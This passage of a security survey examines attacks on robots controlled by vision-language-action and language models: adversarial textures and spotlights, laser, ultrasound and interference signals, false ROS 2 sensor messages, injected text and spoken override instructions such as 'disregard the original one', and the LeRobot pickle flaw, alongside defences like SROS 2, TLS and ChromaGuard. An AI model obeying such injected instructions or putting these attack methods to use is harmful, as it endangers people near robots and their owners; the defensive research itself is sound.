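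An attacker with a surrogate model may not need the target model's weights. Chen and colleagues computed textures on one model and tested them on others. Textures made for OpenVLA caused OpenVLA-OFT to fail in 61.5% to 70.6% of trials. The less closely related π₀.₅ failed in 27.8% to 36.5% of trials, compared with 6.0% or less on clean objects. A vendor's private model might resemble neither, so the textures may cause even fewer failures on it.

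### A coloured spotlight

Attacking with light requires even less preparation than using a printed pattern. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes FLARE, an attack that uses one fixed lamp pointed at the robot's workspace. The attacker chooses the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width, but cannot change them once the lamp is in place.

FLARE searches for a harmful setting by running the model through 300 rounds of simulated tasks. After each round it measures how far the arm strayed from its normal path and whether the task failed, then picks the next setting to try. It doesn't use the model's internals, but the attacker must have a copy to run or some other way to query the model many times. The search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics processor.

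In simulation, Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small, openly available VLA, on three LIBERO groups with 500 trials each. Its success rates fell from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to zero under the optimised light. OpenVLA still had success rates between 1.6% and 11.2%.

An attacker may not need to search for effective settings, since a spotlight with random settings cut SmolVLA's success to 15.4%, 7.8% and 22.4% on the same three groups. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is poor generalisation to ordinary changes in their surroundings. A resident could cause some of the same failures by accident by switching on a coloured lamp.

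On a small real arm, SmolVLA put a red ball in a bin in 67.5% of 40 trials under normal light and in none of 40 under the spotlight. π₀.₅ dropped from 77.5% to 25.0% on the same task. Watanabe and colleagues generated several candidate lights in simulation and kept the one that worked best on the real robot. An attacker without a similar robot to practise on would have to guess which candidate to use. The models learned the task from only 50 demonstrations, with no artificial variation in colour or brightness, so they may be more fragile than a commercial product.

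One defence is to vary the colours and brightness of the training images at random. In simulation, SmolVLA retrained this way succeeded in 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of trials under the optimised light, close to its normal performance. But the model had learned to ignore colour, which the simulated tasks rarely required, and it did just as well when Watanabe and colleagues gave it greyscale images.

The drawback appeared when they told a real robot to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8%, little better than guessing. In nine out of ten of its failures, the retrained model took the wrong ball. A robot like this would pass a robustness test and then, for example, hand someone the wrong one of two similar bottles.

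Watanabe and colleagues propose a modified method, ChromaGuard, which varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness during training, but not hue. With it, SmolVLA chose and moved the correct ball in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. π₀.₅ reached only 51.3% and 55.0%, perhaps because it was already poor at distinguishing the colours. ChromaGuard's success rate was also lower with red and pink objects, whose hues are close. It was 72.5% under attack, and every failure involved the wrong colour.

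### Signals sent into cameras and microphones

Lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference can disturb a sensor without changing anything else in the room. The attacker can switch them on and off and leave nothing behind. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight such attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, all taken from earlier security research.

They call their method "Real-Sim-Real". First they recorded an attack's effect on a real sensor, or took it from the original research. They then added that effect to the simulator's images or spoken instructions at several strengths, which let them test four models on all of LIBERO. Finally, they used the strengths found in simulation to attack a real Franka Panda arm fitted with two cameras and a microphone. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten on the real arm. π₀-FAST is a version of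 π₀ that represents its actions differently.

| Attack | Physical principle | Equipment | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | Strong light saturates the image sensor | Laser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | A projected picture mixes with the real scene | Projector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser colour strip | A flickering laser colours only some rows, because the sensor reads the image row by row | Switched laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
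| Electromagnetic colour strip | Interference makes the camera link lose rows, and the software decodes colours wrongly | Interference source | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | Interference makes the software join parts of different frames | Interference source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | Sound shakes the motion sensor, and the stabiliser corrects for movement that never happened | Ultrasonic speaker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
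| Voice denial of service | Loud ultrasound overwhelms the microphone | Ultrasonic speaker | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Voice spoofing | Modulated ultrasound or laser light makes the microphone register words that nobody spoke | Ultrasonic speaker or laser | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under attack, the arm sometimes dropped what it was holding, hit nearby objects, grasped the wrong item or moved erratically.

Unlike the camera attacks, voice spoofing gives an attacker a limited form of command access, because a false spoken instruction is an order to the robot. In the experiment, the false instruction was to disregard the original one and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT failed all ten runs, while π₀ and π₀-FAST mostly carried on with the original task. Lu and colleagues think OpenVLA-OFT is especially vulnerable to false instructions because the instruction strongly influences how the model processes images.

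Lu and colleagues name the types of equipment but give no working distances, so their results do not show whether someone could attack from across a room or outside a window. A laser needs a clear path to the lens or microphone, and a projector needs one to the lens or to a surface in the camera's view. Ultrasound and electromagnetic interference do not need an optical path, but both weaken with distance, and walls block much of the ultrasound. The blur attack works only on cameras with motion-based stabilisation.

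The figures from Lu and colleagues only loosely support the strong agreement they report between simulation and reality. Light projection at its strongest simulated setting barely affected π₀, which still succeeded in 77% to 98% of trials, depending on the group of tasks. Under light projection on the real arm, π₀ succeeded in one of ten runs. The simulation correctly identified attacks that can do harm but badly underestimated some of them. Ten runs per attack are enough to show a drop from ten successes to none, but too few to rank the attacks.

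They also tried adversarial training, replacing 30% of the training data with images under simulated attack. This raised OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Object from zero to 66.6% against medium-strength ultrasound blur, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% against electromagnetic truncation. The training and the test used the same six camera attacks, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work against a signal the developers had not anticipated.

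### What the attacker must know beforehand

| Attack | Camera view | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADA and UPA | Images like those the robot sees | Correct actions for those images | All the weights |
| EDPA | Images like those the robot sees | Matching instructions | Image and language encoders |
| Partial-observation patch | The first 10 to 40 frames | The instruction and the robot's first movements | Attention maps and other internals |
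| Tex3D | Camera position and the object's exact shape | The task and the robot's usual path | All the weights, or a surrogate's |
| VLAGuard's test patch | Images like those the robot sees | The instruction | All the weights |
| FLARE | Enough of the workspace to simulate it | Typical tasks | A copy to run, without its internals |
| Phantom Menace | Location of the camera or microphone | None | None, though the researchers chose strengths using the same models |

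Someone who owns the same type of robot could learn much of this at home, including the usual camera view and how the robot reacts to a lamp. They would not necessarily learn the model's weights.

### A visitor, a parcel and a temporary worker

A visitor to a home can see where the robot's cameras are and may watch it work. The visitor could leave a printed patch on a kitchen counter, but would need to know the model, or have a good surrogate, to compute the pattern. An 18-centimetre patch on a stand would also look odd, and the resident could throw it away. If the robot moves from room to room, the patch would be in view only some of the time. The real-world tests by Lu, Chen, Watanabe, Xiaofei Wang and their colleagues all used robot arms at a workspace, where the scene changes much less.

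A coloured lamp is the visitor's easiest option. It looks ordinary, stays on after the visitor leaves and may do harm without any computation. Its effect would depend on whether the vendor had trained the robot for the varied lighting found in homes. A visitor could use lasers or interference sources without knowing anything about the model, but would have to bring the equipment and use it near the robot, where they could also cover the lens by hand.

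The sender of a parcel never enters the home and cannot know the lighting or where the robot will stand, but does control the exact shape and appearance of an object that the robot may pick up, as in Tex3D. The sender could print the same pattern on thousands of boxes, so a low success rate might be acceptable. However, the sender again lacks access to the robot's model, and with a poorly matched surrogate, the attack would probably fail in most homes. Where it worked, the robot would most likely drop or misplace the parcel, and the threat would end once someone recycled the box.

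A temporary worker in a warehouse has the best opportunity of the three. A picking arm may repeat the same task under the same lights for weeks, in conditions much closer to those of the experiments. The worker can study the station over several shifts, photograph it from near the camera, and put a label on a bin or adjust a lamp. To use the partial-observation attack, the worker would also need read access to the robot's systems to get its own frames and movement data. A worker who only wants to stop the arm can press the emergency stop or put tape over the camera. A patch or lamp would appeal mainly to someone who wants the fault to continue after the shift ends and to look like the robot's mistake.

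## Robots built on ROS 2: who can publish a false sensor message

An attacker who gains access to a robot's software can fake a sensor reading without fooling the camera. On a robot that runs ROS 2, programs exchange camera frames, distance measurements and movement commands as messages. ROS 2 does not check which program sent a message unless the developers turn on its security features.

### Publishing and subscribing

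Each ROS 2 program, or node, publishes to some topics and subscribes to others. On a wheeled robot, the laser scanner's driver might publish distances to one topic, while the steering program subscribes to that topic and publishes speeds to another. Neither program's code has to refer to the other, so a developer can swap in a newer or simulated scanner without rewriting the steering program.

The same design lets another program pose as the scanner. A topic can have several publishers, and a subscriber receives messages from all of them. Programs in the same DDS domain, a group that shares topics, find each other automatically over the network, and no central server decides who may join. DDS originally relied on the network being secure and had no authentication, encryption or access control, according to *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018). A later standard, DDS Security,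 added all three. ROS 2 leaves them off by default, so its messages are sent unencrypted, according to *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

A program that joins an unsecured domain can subscribe to the camera topic (read access), publish false frames to it (write access) and publish speeds to the movement topic (command access). The program can run on the robot or on another computer on the local network. Unitree's humanoids and quadrupeds, and MiR's warehouse robots, have had interfaces that accepted messages from unauthenticated senders.

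### The original ROS

The first version of ROS was equally open. It had a central program, the master, which told nodes where to find each other and trusted every node that connected. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) describes three searches of the public internet for exposed masters, made between December 2017 and January 2018. Each search found more than 100, over 70% of them at universities or research institutions. Judging by the topic names, between 12 and 19 of the systems in each search were robots with both sensors and motors.

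With the owners' consent, DeMarinis and colleagues read the camera of one robot at an American university and made the robot move. They also found two of their own robots among the results, though they had not meant to make either public. Another 18 to 28 systems per search seemed to have sensors but no motors, so an intruder could have read their sensor data but would have had nothing to move.

In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues tested what an attacker could do from inside a company, since most factory robots are not on the public internet. They built a mostly simulated assembly line with six Universal Robots arms, using ROS and ROS-Industrial, a set of extensions for factory equipment. They divided the network into five levels, following industrial security guidelines, and hardened the computers that controlled the arms. Then they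 attacked the line as a red team, a group that acts as an adversary with a set goal.

| Attack | What the attacker needed first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Running code through a flaw in a core ROS package | Control of a developer's computer, and login keys it already shared with the central control station | Control of the central station, which could command the arms |
| Flooding the network with connection requests | Control of one control station | Disrupted messages between other machines |
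| Person in the middle | Control of a machine on the network | Ability to intercept, change or replay messages between a publisher and its subscriber |
| Entry through a robot's own controller | An unprotected controller with known flaws | Access to the ROS network, from which the other attacks were possible |

An attacker between the operator and the robot has the access that BadWAM assumes, and can replay old readings to the operator while sending the robot new commands. The first three attacks began from a machine the attacker already controlled, and the study did not cover how the attacker got into it. In the fourth, the team acted as insiders and used known flaws to take over an unprotected robot controller. The code-execution attack could also require a user's help.

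The attackers compromised five of the six arms. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit a commercial protection product on the sixth arm's controller with saving it, although their results table lists that arm as compromised. Some of the researchers worked for the company that sells the product, which also partly funded the study. Two other arms had the same product and still carried out the attackers' false commands, because the commands came from control stations that the product had learned to trust.

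### False laser readings for a language model

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested false sensor messages on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. The robot was steered by a language model and ran ROS 2 without its security features. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in each of 360 directions. One program groups these distances into eight sectors, such as front and front-left, and describes each in words as clear or close. Another program inserts the description into the language model's standing instructions as the robot's current surroundings. The model outputs an action, such as moving forward, turning left or stopping, and the program converts it into a speed.

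The attacker's program published invented scans ten times a second. Dorzhiev tried three of them on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs each.

| False scan | Response the attacker wanted | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, all other sectors clear | Turn left | 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles 0.3 metres away in every sector | Stop | 30 of 30 |
| Clear ahead, obstacles in the other seven sectors | Stop | 30 of 30 |

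Dorzhiev notes that a perfect score is expected because the model treats the description it receives as true. The false scan showed an obstacle directly ahead, so turning away was a sensible response. The experiment shows that nothing in the controller compared the scan with another sensor or with earlier scans.

The test was also easier than a real attack because no genuine scans were arriving at the same time. On a working robot, the subscriber would receive a mix of genuine and false messages, and an obstacle might appear and vanish in the model's input several times a second.

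*RIPA*'s larger experiments test false instructions in text, such as a robot might read from a label. Dorzhiev ran three wordings 100 times each on five models, and the attack succeeded in 83.5% of runs on average. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n obeyed every time. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B always ignored the plainest wording and always obeyed the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs, depending on the wording, and was the only one of the five that also received the false laser scans.

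### Why an attacker would bother with the sensor

Dorzhiev raises an objection to his own laser experiment, which also applies to much of the research on altered images. It runs as follows:

1. The attacker can publish false scans because the network accepts messages from any program.
2. The same network accepts movement commands from any program.
3. A false movement command makes the robot do what the attacker wants.
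4. An attacker who can command the robot directly has no reason to falsify its sensors.

The first two premises are clearly true of the system that Dorzhiev tested, though other systems may differ. He concedes that the attacker could take control of that system with movement commands alone.

A network can protect commands but leave sensor data open. DDS Security is configured separately for each topic, as Lauser, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Data Distribution and Redistribution*, and an owner can let unauthenticated programs join the domain and use only the unprotected topics. A developer might leave the camera topic unprotected to save computing time, since video involves far more data than speed commands. Access rules can produce the same split in a fully secured system. If an attacker takes over a camera program that has permission to publish images but not movement commands,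 the attacker can influence the robot only by sending false images to its model.

Safety checks weaken the third premise. If a program blocks forward movement whenever the latest scan shows something within half a metre, an attacker who orders the robot to drive at a person will fail unless they also publish a scan with nothing in the way. Dorzhiev describes a related monitor, which allows a movement only if the language model has chosen it. A false scan would get past that monitor by causing the model to choose the movement.

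His experiments did not include such a monitor, however. All three false scans showed obstacles that did not exist, and none hid a real one, which an attacker would have to do to cause a collision. A safety scanner wired directly to the motors' cut-off would also stop the robot, whatever messages the attacker published.

The last premise assumes that the attacker cares only about how the robot moves. An attacker may instead want the robot to appear to have made a mistake, perhaps to discredit its maker or to hide sabotage. A false scan would serve this purpose better than a false command, because the logs would contain an obstacle and a reasonable response to it rather than a movement that the model never chose. The deception would fail if the logs identified the sender of each message, or if a camera had recorded an empty corridor.

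Dorzhiev also argues that only false scans can show whether the model checks its sensors, since a direct command bypasses the model. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't give an attacker a reason to send false scans.

On an unsecured ROS 2 network, anyone who can publish sensor messages can usually publish commands too, so an attacker who only wants the robot to move or stop would publish a command. Falsifying sensor data becomes worthwhile when the developers have protected the commands or when the attacker expects somebody to check what happened.

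### What SROS 2 authenticates and encrypts

SROS 2 is a set of tools for configuring DDS Security on a robot. The owner sets up a certificate authority, which is trusted to sign digital identities, and gives each participant (usually one program) a certificate and a private key. When two participants connect, they exchange three messages to prove their identities to each other and agree on a secret key. Lauser and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to confirm that this handshake achieves both aims.

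The owner also signs two kinds of file. A permissions file lists the topics that a participant may publish or subscribe to. A governance file sets whether the messages on each topic are unprotected, signed or encrypted. Both signing and encryption let the receiver detect a changed message, but only encryption hides the contents.

If every topic is encrypted and the permissions are set correctly, a stranger on the Wi-Fi can no longer view the camera, inject frames or send commands. Dorzhiev acknowledges that SROS 2 would have blocked the false laser scans. But the certificate only identifies the program that published a reading, so the reading may still be false.

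### Messages altered before SROS 2 protects them

Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, changed messages inside the robot's own software before SROS 2 signed and encrypted them, so the false messages reached other programs as authentic. The attacker must already be able to run code with an ordinary user's privileges in the same environment as the robot's programs, but does not need root access, the SROS 2 keys or physical access to the robot. Shen and colleagues assume that the code arrives in a compromised third-party package or container (a ready-made bundle of software).

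The test used a real Franka arm that was supposed to pick up an object and put it down. The attacker steered the arm by keyboard while a simulated copy performed the intended task. Joint readings from the simulation, with small vibrations added to make them look natural, replaced the real ones. An attempt succeeded if the arm carried out unauthorised actions while the operator's screen showed the normal task. All 100 attempts without SROS 2 succeeded, as did all 100 with it. Messages took less than 3 milliseconds to pass through the altered software, well within the 33 milliseconds between joint readings, and none were lost.

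Shen and colleagues then ran the attack 100 times against each of four automatic checks on the joint readings.

| What the check looked for | Attacks that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| Positions, speeds or forces outside the normal range | 98% |
| Speeds that do not match the change in position | 100% |
| Vibrations not shared between joints as in a real arm | 95% |
| Patterns over time that differ from recordings of the real arm | 87% |

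Each check examined only the numbers the attacker had forged. The threat model excludes any independent sensor watching the arm. A person standing beside the arm would have seen immediately that something was wrong.

There is much less evidence on camera images. Shen and colleagues forged still images from two cameras to show the object in its intended place after the task, but they report no success rate for these forgeries. They consider it impractical to forge several consistent live video streams in real time. Their experiment shows that an attacker can deceive whoever checks the finished task, but it does not establish whether the same attacker could feed a VLA false video while the arm is moving.

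The attacker in this study can send commands to the robot and publish false sensor readings. The commands move the arm, and the false readings hide the movement, including from the robot's own control model, which keeps planning as if the simulated arm were the real one.

A guest with the Wi-Fi password could not do this without first getting code onto the robot's computer. But developers install a lot of outside software. Shen and colleagues counted 4,429 ROS-related container images on a public registry. Images from well-known verified publishers accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million downloads, and about 4,400 images from everyone else made up the remaining 7.6 million. They do not suggest that any of the images are malicious.

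DDS Security assumes that the operating system beneath it is secure, as DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) pointed out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*. They attacked DDS Security by running a program that spied on the encryption software and by tampering with a security configuration file. Shen and colleagues recommend signing each reading at the sensor, before any ordinary program can access it. They reported their own findings to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged and discussed them.

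### Weaknesses in DDS Security

Some attacks on a secured network do not require running code on the victim's computer. Lauser and colleagues found that DDS Security's encryption does not stop an attacker from recording a message and sending it again, because the receiver decrypts messages without checking for repeats. An attacker who cannot decrypt the robot's video could still replay an encrypted frame, but would have to guess from the timing what it showed.

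They demonstrated the replay on OpenDDS, an open-source version of DDS, using a sample messaging program and no robot. The attack works only if the system encrypts a message's contents but leaves its sequence number unprotected. Signing or encrypting the whole message, or its accompanying data, prevents it. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), by ROS 2's designers, states that encryption prevents replay, which is not always true. But Deng and colleagues found that SROS 2 signs messages by default. If the signature covers the whole message, a robot with the default settings should be safe from this attack.

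Even when messages are signed, any subscriber to a topic could forge a message from the publisher under the basic settings, because all the subscribers share the key that verifies the topic's messages. A compromised program that is only allowed to receive camera frames might therefore be able to forge them. DDS Security offers a stronger setting that prevents this, but OpenDDS did not support it when Lauser and colleagues ran their tests.

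Deng and colleagues looked for flaws that a malicious robot could exploit after the owner had admitted it to a secured group. They found four, using a formal model of ROS 2 and then simulated and physical robots. Two of them let the robot keep using permissions that the owner had withdrawn, either by presenting an old permissions file or by not restarting with the new one, so it could still publish to a forbidden topic. The other two reveal how the system is organised, including which robots use which topics. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the flaws and added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but had no complete automatic solution at the time.

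An outsider can also learn about a secured network by listening to its traffic. *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (2019) reports that participants exchange their permission lists unencrypted during the handshake. An eavesdropper can learn from these lists which program handles the camera and which one sends commands, although the lists contain no images.

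Other flaws are specific to particular DDS products. Tenable's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) describes a mistake in how some vendors' DDS software checks permissions files. It could let an attacker create participants that a secured system accepts as genuine and take full control of that system. Trend Micro's *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* lists 13 vulnerabilities across six widely used DDS implementations, plus one in the standard itself. Trend Micro says the vendors have since patched or mitigated the flaws in their products. Quality varies between implementations. X41 D-Sec's *Audit and Fuzzing of Cyclone DDS* (2024) found only two vulnerabilities in Cyclone DDS, which ROS 2 can use, and rated one medium and one low.

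### How many systems are open

Newer internet searches have looked for DDS itself. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a thesis, reports that researchers found more than 600 publicly reachable DDS services in 34 countries within a month. That is several times the number of ROS masters that DeMarinis and colleagues found, but many of the 600 may have nothing to do with robots, because railways, cars and medical scanners also use DDS. Neither count includes robots that are open only to devices on their local network, where a guest or a contractor could reach them.

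None of these studies measured how many ROS 2 robots run with SROS 2 enabled. Dorzhiev calls the unsecured default the common configuration in practice but gives no figure. The thesis offers indirect support from a survey in which 73% of ROS users said they had invested too little in security. Turning on SROS 2 also requires someone to create and distribute keys and permissions for every program. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools meant to simplify that job but warns that it remains prone to human error.

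## LeRobot's policy server: when the model runs on another computer

SROS 2 protects only the messages that ROS 2 programs send each other through DDS. A robot may send camera images to a model on another computer over a separate connection, with its own security settings or none. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning software, is a well-documented example. In versions up to 0.5.1, anyone who could reach its policy server over a network could run their own code on the computer hosting it.

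### Why the model runs elsewhere

Large models need more memory and computing power than many robots have. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, a tutorial for LeRobot, π₀ needs 14 gigabytes of memory to run, and the smaller SmolVLA needs about two. A developer can run the model on a computer with a powerful graphics processor and leave only a light client program on the robot. The robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics recommends this setup for slow VLAs such as π₀ and SmolVLA in its guide *Async Inference*.

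The network doesn't have to slow the robot down much. With SmolVLA on a high-end desktop graphics card, Hugging Face measured a round trip of less than 0.1 seconds over a local network. The robot kept moving while the server computed, so it finished tasks about twice as fast as when it waited for each action chunk. Its success rate was about the same.

LeRobot's server starts without a model. When the client connects, it specifies which model to load and how many actions to return at a time. It then sends observations, which typically exceed four megabytes because they include high-resolution images from several cameras. The server returns a chunk of actions, 50 by default, which lasts about 1.7 seconds on a robot that performs 30 actions per second. The client requests a new chunk before the old one runs out and can average the two where they overlap. Averaging would reduce the effect of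 a single false chunk, but not of a long series of them.

### The flaw

The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25874, combined several weaknesses, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2026). The server and client did not authenticate each other, and their connection did not use TLS, the encryption that protects most websites. Both programs also unpacked incoming data with pickle, a Python format that can store almost any object together with instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the data runs those instructions, so whoever sends it can choose what code runs.

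The robot's client had the same weakness when it unpacked the actions the server sent back. Because the client opens the connection itself, an attacker who wants to run code on the robot's side must take over the server, impersonate it or alter its replies on the way. A stranger who broke into the server could then attack the client of any robot that used it.

Hugging Face knew pickle was dangerous and had created Safetensors, a safer format for model weights. Valentin Lobstein, the researcher at the security company VulnCheck who published the flaw, noted the irony that LeRobot still used pickle, The Hacker News reported. He also found comments in LeRobot's code that made a security checker skip the risky lines.

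VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. GCVE (2026), another public vulnerability database, reproduces the full scoring, which leaves the field for physical safety undefined and counts no harm to other systems. The score therefore measures damage to the computer that runs LeRobot, but not the harm a robot arm might do to someone beside it.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker who exploits the flaw runs code inside the server program, with that program's privileges. The attacker would not need root access to read the robot's observations or change its actions, since the server already handles both. The table compares this position with other attacker positions on the same unencrypted connection.

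| Attacker's position | Read access | Write access | Command access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to the connection | Yes | No | No |
| Altering traffic between robot and server | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the returned actions |
| Running code on the server | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the returned actions |
| Running code in the robot's client | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sending actions to the robot |

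Someone running code on the server could also copy the model's weights, which would give them white-box knowledge. They would then have everything BadWAM's attacker has, and they could change the actions too.

The harm could extend beyond the robot. According to The Hacker News, the security company Resecurity warned that such servers often run with high privileges and have access to internal networks and datasets. An attacker might steal login credentials or a laboratory's research data, or move on to other machines, even if the robot keeps moving correctly.

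The physical danger depends on which robot is connected. The tutorial's example is the SO-100, a small hobby arm, but LeRobot also supports Unitree's G1 humanoid.

### Disclosure and the uncertain fix

The maintainers knew about the problem for months before most users could have heard of it. The dates below come from GCVE, The Hacker News and Hugging Face's release announcement.

| Date | Event |
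|---|---|
| December 2025 | A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reports the flaw to the LeRobot team |
| January 2026 | The team acknowledges the risk and says that part of the code needs almost complete rewriting |
| 6 February | VulnCheck reserves a CVE number |
| 27 February | The flaw becomes public, according to the CVE record |
| 23 April | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record |
| Late April | The flaw is still unpatched |
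| 7 July | Hugging Face announces LeRobot 0.6.0 |

Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said it had so far been "primarily a research and prototyping tool", so the security of deployed robots had not been a strong focus. He said the team would pay much closer attention to security as more people used LeRobot in production. This reasonably explains why the experimental code lacked authentication, but it doesn't reduce the risk to robots that were already connected, because the software accepted connections the same way in prototypes and in commercial use.

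It is unclear whether Hugging Face has fixed the flaw. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* gives 0.6.0 as the planned release for a fix. Hugging Face's announcement of that release, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a database entry last changed on 16 July, lists nine affected releases from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1 and no fixed one. The CVE record, updated two days earlier, also stops at 0.5.1. Both entries could stop there because 0.6.0 fixed the flaw or because nobody has checked 0.6.0. Anyone running a policy server should inspect the code before relying on the upgrade.

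According to SecureLayer7, a security company, the proposed fix would replace pickle with Safetensors and JSON, a plain text format. This would stop attackers from running code in the way the CVE describes, but it would not by itself encrypt the connection or check who is connecting. Someone on the network could still watch the robot's cameras, replace its images and change the returned actions. In late August 2026, Hugging Face's tutorial still gave no instructions for authentication or encryption.

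### In the laboratory and on the internet

The tutorial's example server accepts connections only from programs on its own machine. The tutorial also covers running the server and the robot on separate machines, which requires the user to open the server to a network. On a laboratory network, a student, a visitor with the Wi-Fi password or someone controlling an infected laptop could then reach it. A user who rents a cloud computer for the model might give the server a public address, which would let anyone on the internet try to connect. A virtual private network, an encrypted connection that admits only approved machines, would avoid this without any change to LeRobot.

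The only count of exposed servers is poorly supported. CipherWatch (2026), a security news site, reports that a search with Shodan, which catalogues devices on the internet, found about 340 reachable LeRobot servers. The site does not say who ran the search, and none of the vulnerability databases repeats the figure. CipherWatch suggests that the true number is much higher because many servers sit behind NAT, which lets several machines share one internet address, but NAT normally blocks unexpected connections from outside, so those servers would be harder to reach. The site also refers to a 30-day disclosure period, although according to the CVE record, the flaw became public 55 days before the record was published. Even an accurate count would not show how many of the servers had a robot attached.

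There is no sign so far that anyone has used the flaw against a working robot, though a small laboratory might not notice an intrusion or might have no reason to report it. Resecurity confirmed the flaw on version 0.4.3 in a test environment. On 24 April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed only a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works) and judged that attackers could automate the attack. At the end of September, GCVE displayed a statistical forecast with a just under 1% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, higher than for about 60% of scored flaws. The forecast covers exploitation anywhere, so it is a poor guide to the risk to one exposed server.

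### The argument in *ANNIE*

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, argue that altering a robot's images is feasible because most of the work of running a VLA now takes place in the cloud. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The processors on robots are too weak for the models, so robots send their images to cloud servers.
2. The images mostly travel over networks open to the public, such as public Wi-Fi.
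3. An attacker on such a network can easily change what passes over it.
4. The attacker can therefore feed the model altered images.

The attack aims to cause physical danger rather than task failure. The paper defines three kinds of violation, drawing on an international standard for robots that work near people. A critical violation brings a hazardous tool too close to a person. A dangerous violation moves an object too fast or releases it at the wrong moment. A risky violation is a collision with something the robot should not touch. Against two models, ACT and Baku, the attack caused critical, dangerous and risky violations in 52%, 67% and 50% of attempts on average.

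The first premise is true of many large models but fits ACT, one of the two tested models, poorly. ACT is small enough that Hugging Face ran it on a 2021 laptop in about 0.1 seconds per action chunk. A robot using ACT could easily keep its images on board or on a computer connected by cable.

The third premise holds only if the connection is unprotected. It held for LeRobot up to version 0.5.1. But Huang and colleagues present it as a general property of cloud inference and do not discuss encryption in their threat model.

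At each step of their method, an extra model that they trained, the "attack leader", works out a harmful action. The attacker then calculates image changes that should make the robot's model produce that action. If the connection is open, an attacker who can change traffic in both directions could send the harmful action directly, because the robot's actions return over the same connection as its images. This attacker wouldn't need the model's weights, which are required to calculate the image changes.

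Huang and colleagues also name two attacks that do not depend on the cloud. A camera supplier could hide malicious circuitry in the camera, or an attacker could tamper with the robot's memory controller and change the stored pixels. Both require far more effort than joining a public Wi-Fi network, but encrypting the robot's traffic would not make either one harder.

### What encryption would stop

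Like SROS 2 with encryption turned on, TLS uses certificates to prove identity, hides the contents of messages and reveals any change to them. The client must check the server's certificate, or an impostor could present its own and read every message.

Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server. The server can also require each client to prove its identity with its own certificate or a secret token. The table shows what each arrangement would do for a robot that uses a policy server.

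| Attacker | TLS with server authentication | TLS with client authentication as well |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the Wi-Fi | Cannot read images or actions | Same |
| Someone altering traffic on the way | Cannot change messages undetected, but can block them | Same |
| False policy server | Stopped | Stopped |
| Stranger who connects to the real server | Not stopped | Stopped, unless they have stolen a client's credentials |
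| Intruder on the server, or staff of the cloud host | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Malicious program on the robot's computer | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Someone who alters the scene or the camera | Not stopped | Not stopped |

TLS would thus defeat the public Wi-Fi attacker that Huang and colleagues emphasize most. That attacker could still block the connection, and a LeRobot client would then finish its queued actions and stop. Stopping is usually safe for an arm on a table, but less safe for a robot holding a hot pan or balancing on two legs.

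Server authentication alone would not have prevented the main attack in CVE-2026-25874, because a stranger could still have opened an encrypted connection to the genuine server and sent it harmful data. For a server on the internet, checking the client's identity matters at least as much as encrypting the images. On a laboratory's own network, both matter, because a visitor could connect to the server or try to intercept its traffic.

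The server has to decrypt the images before the model can use them, so the server's operator can see them too. A developer who rents a cloud computer has to trust the company that runs it, just as the owner of a home robot has to trust the vendor's cloud.

### OpenTau's choice of message format

OpenTau's *Deployment* describes another policy server, whose client typically runs alongside ROS 2 on the robot. The server and client exchange messages in Protocol Buffers, a format in which developers define each message's fields, such as numbers or text, in advance. Unpacking these messages does not run code supplied by the sender, as unpacking pickle data can.

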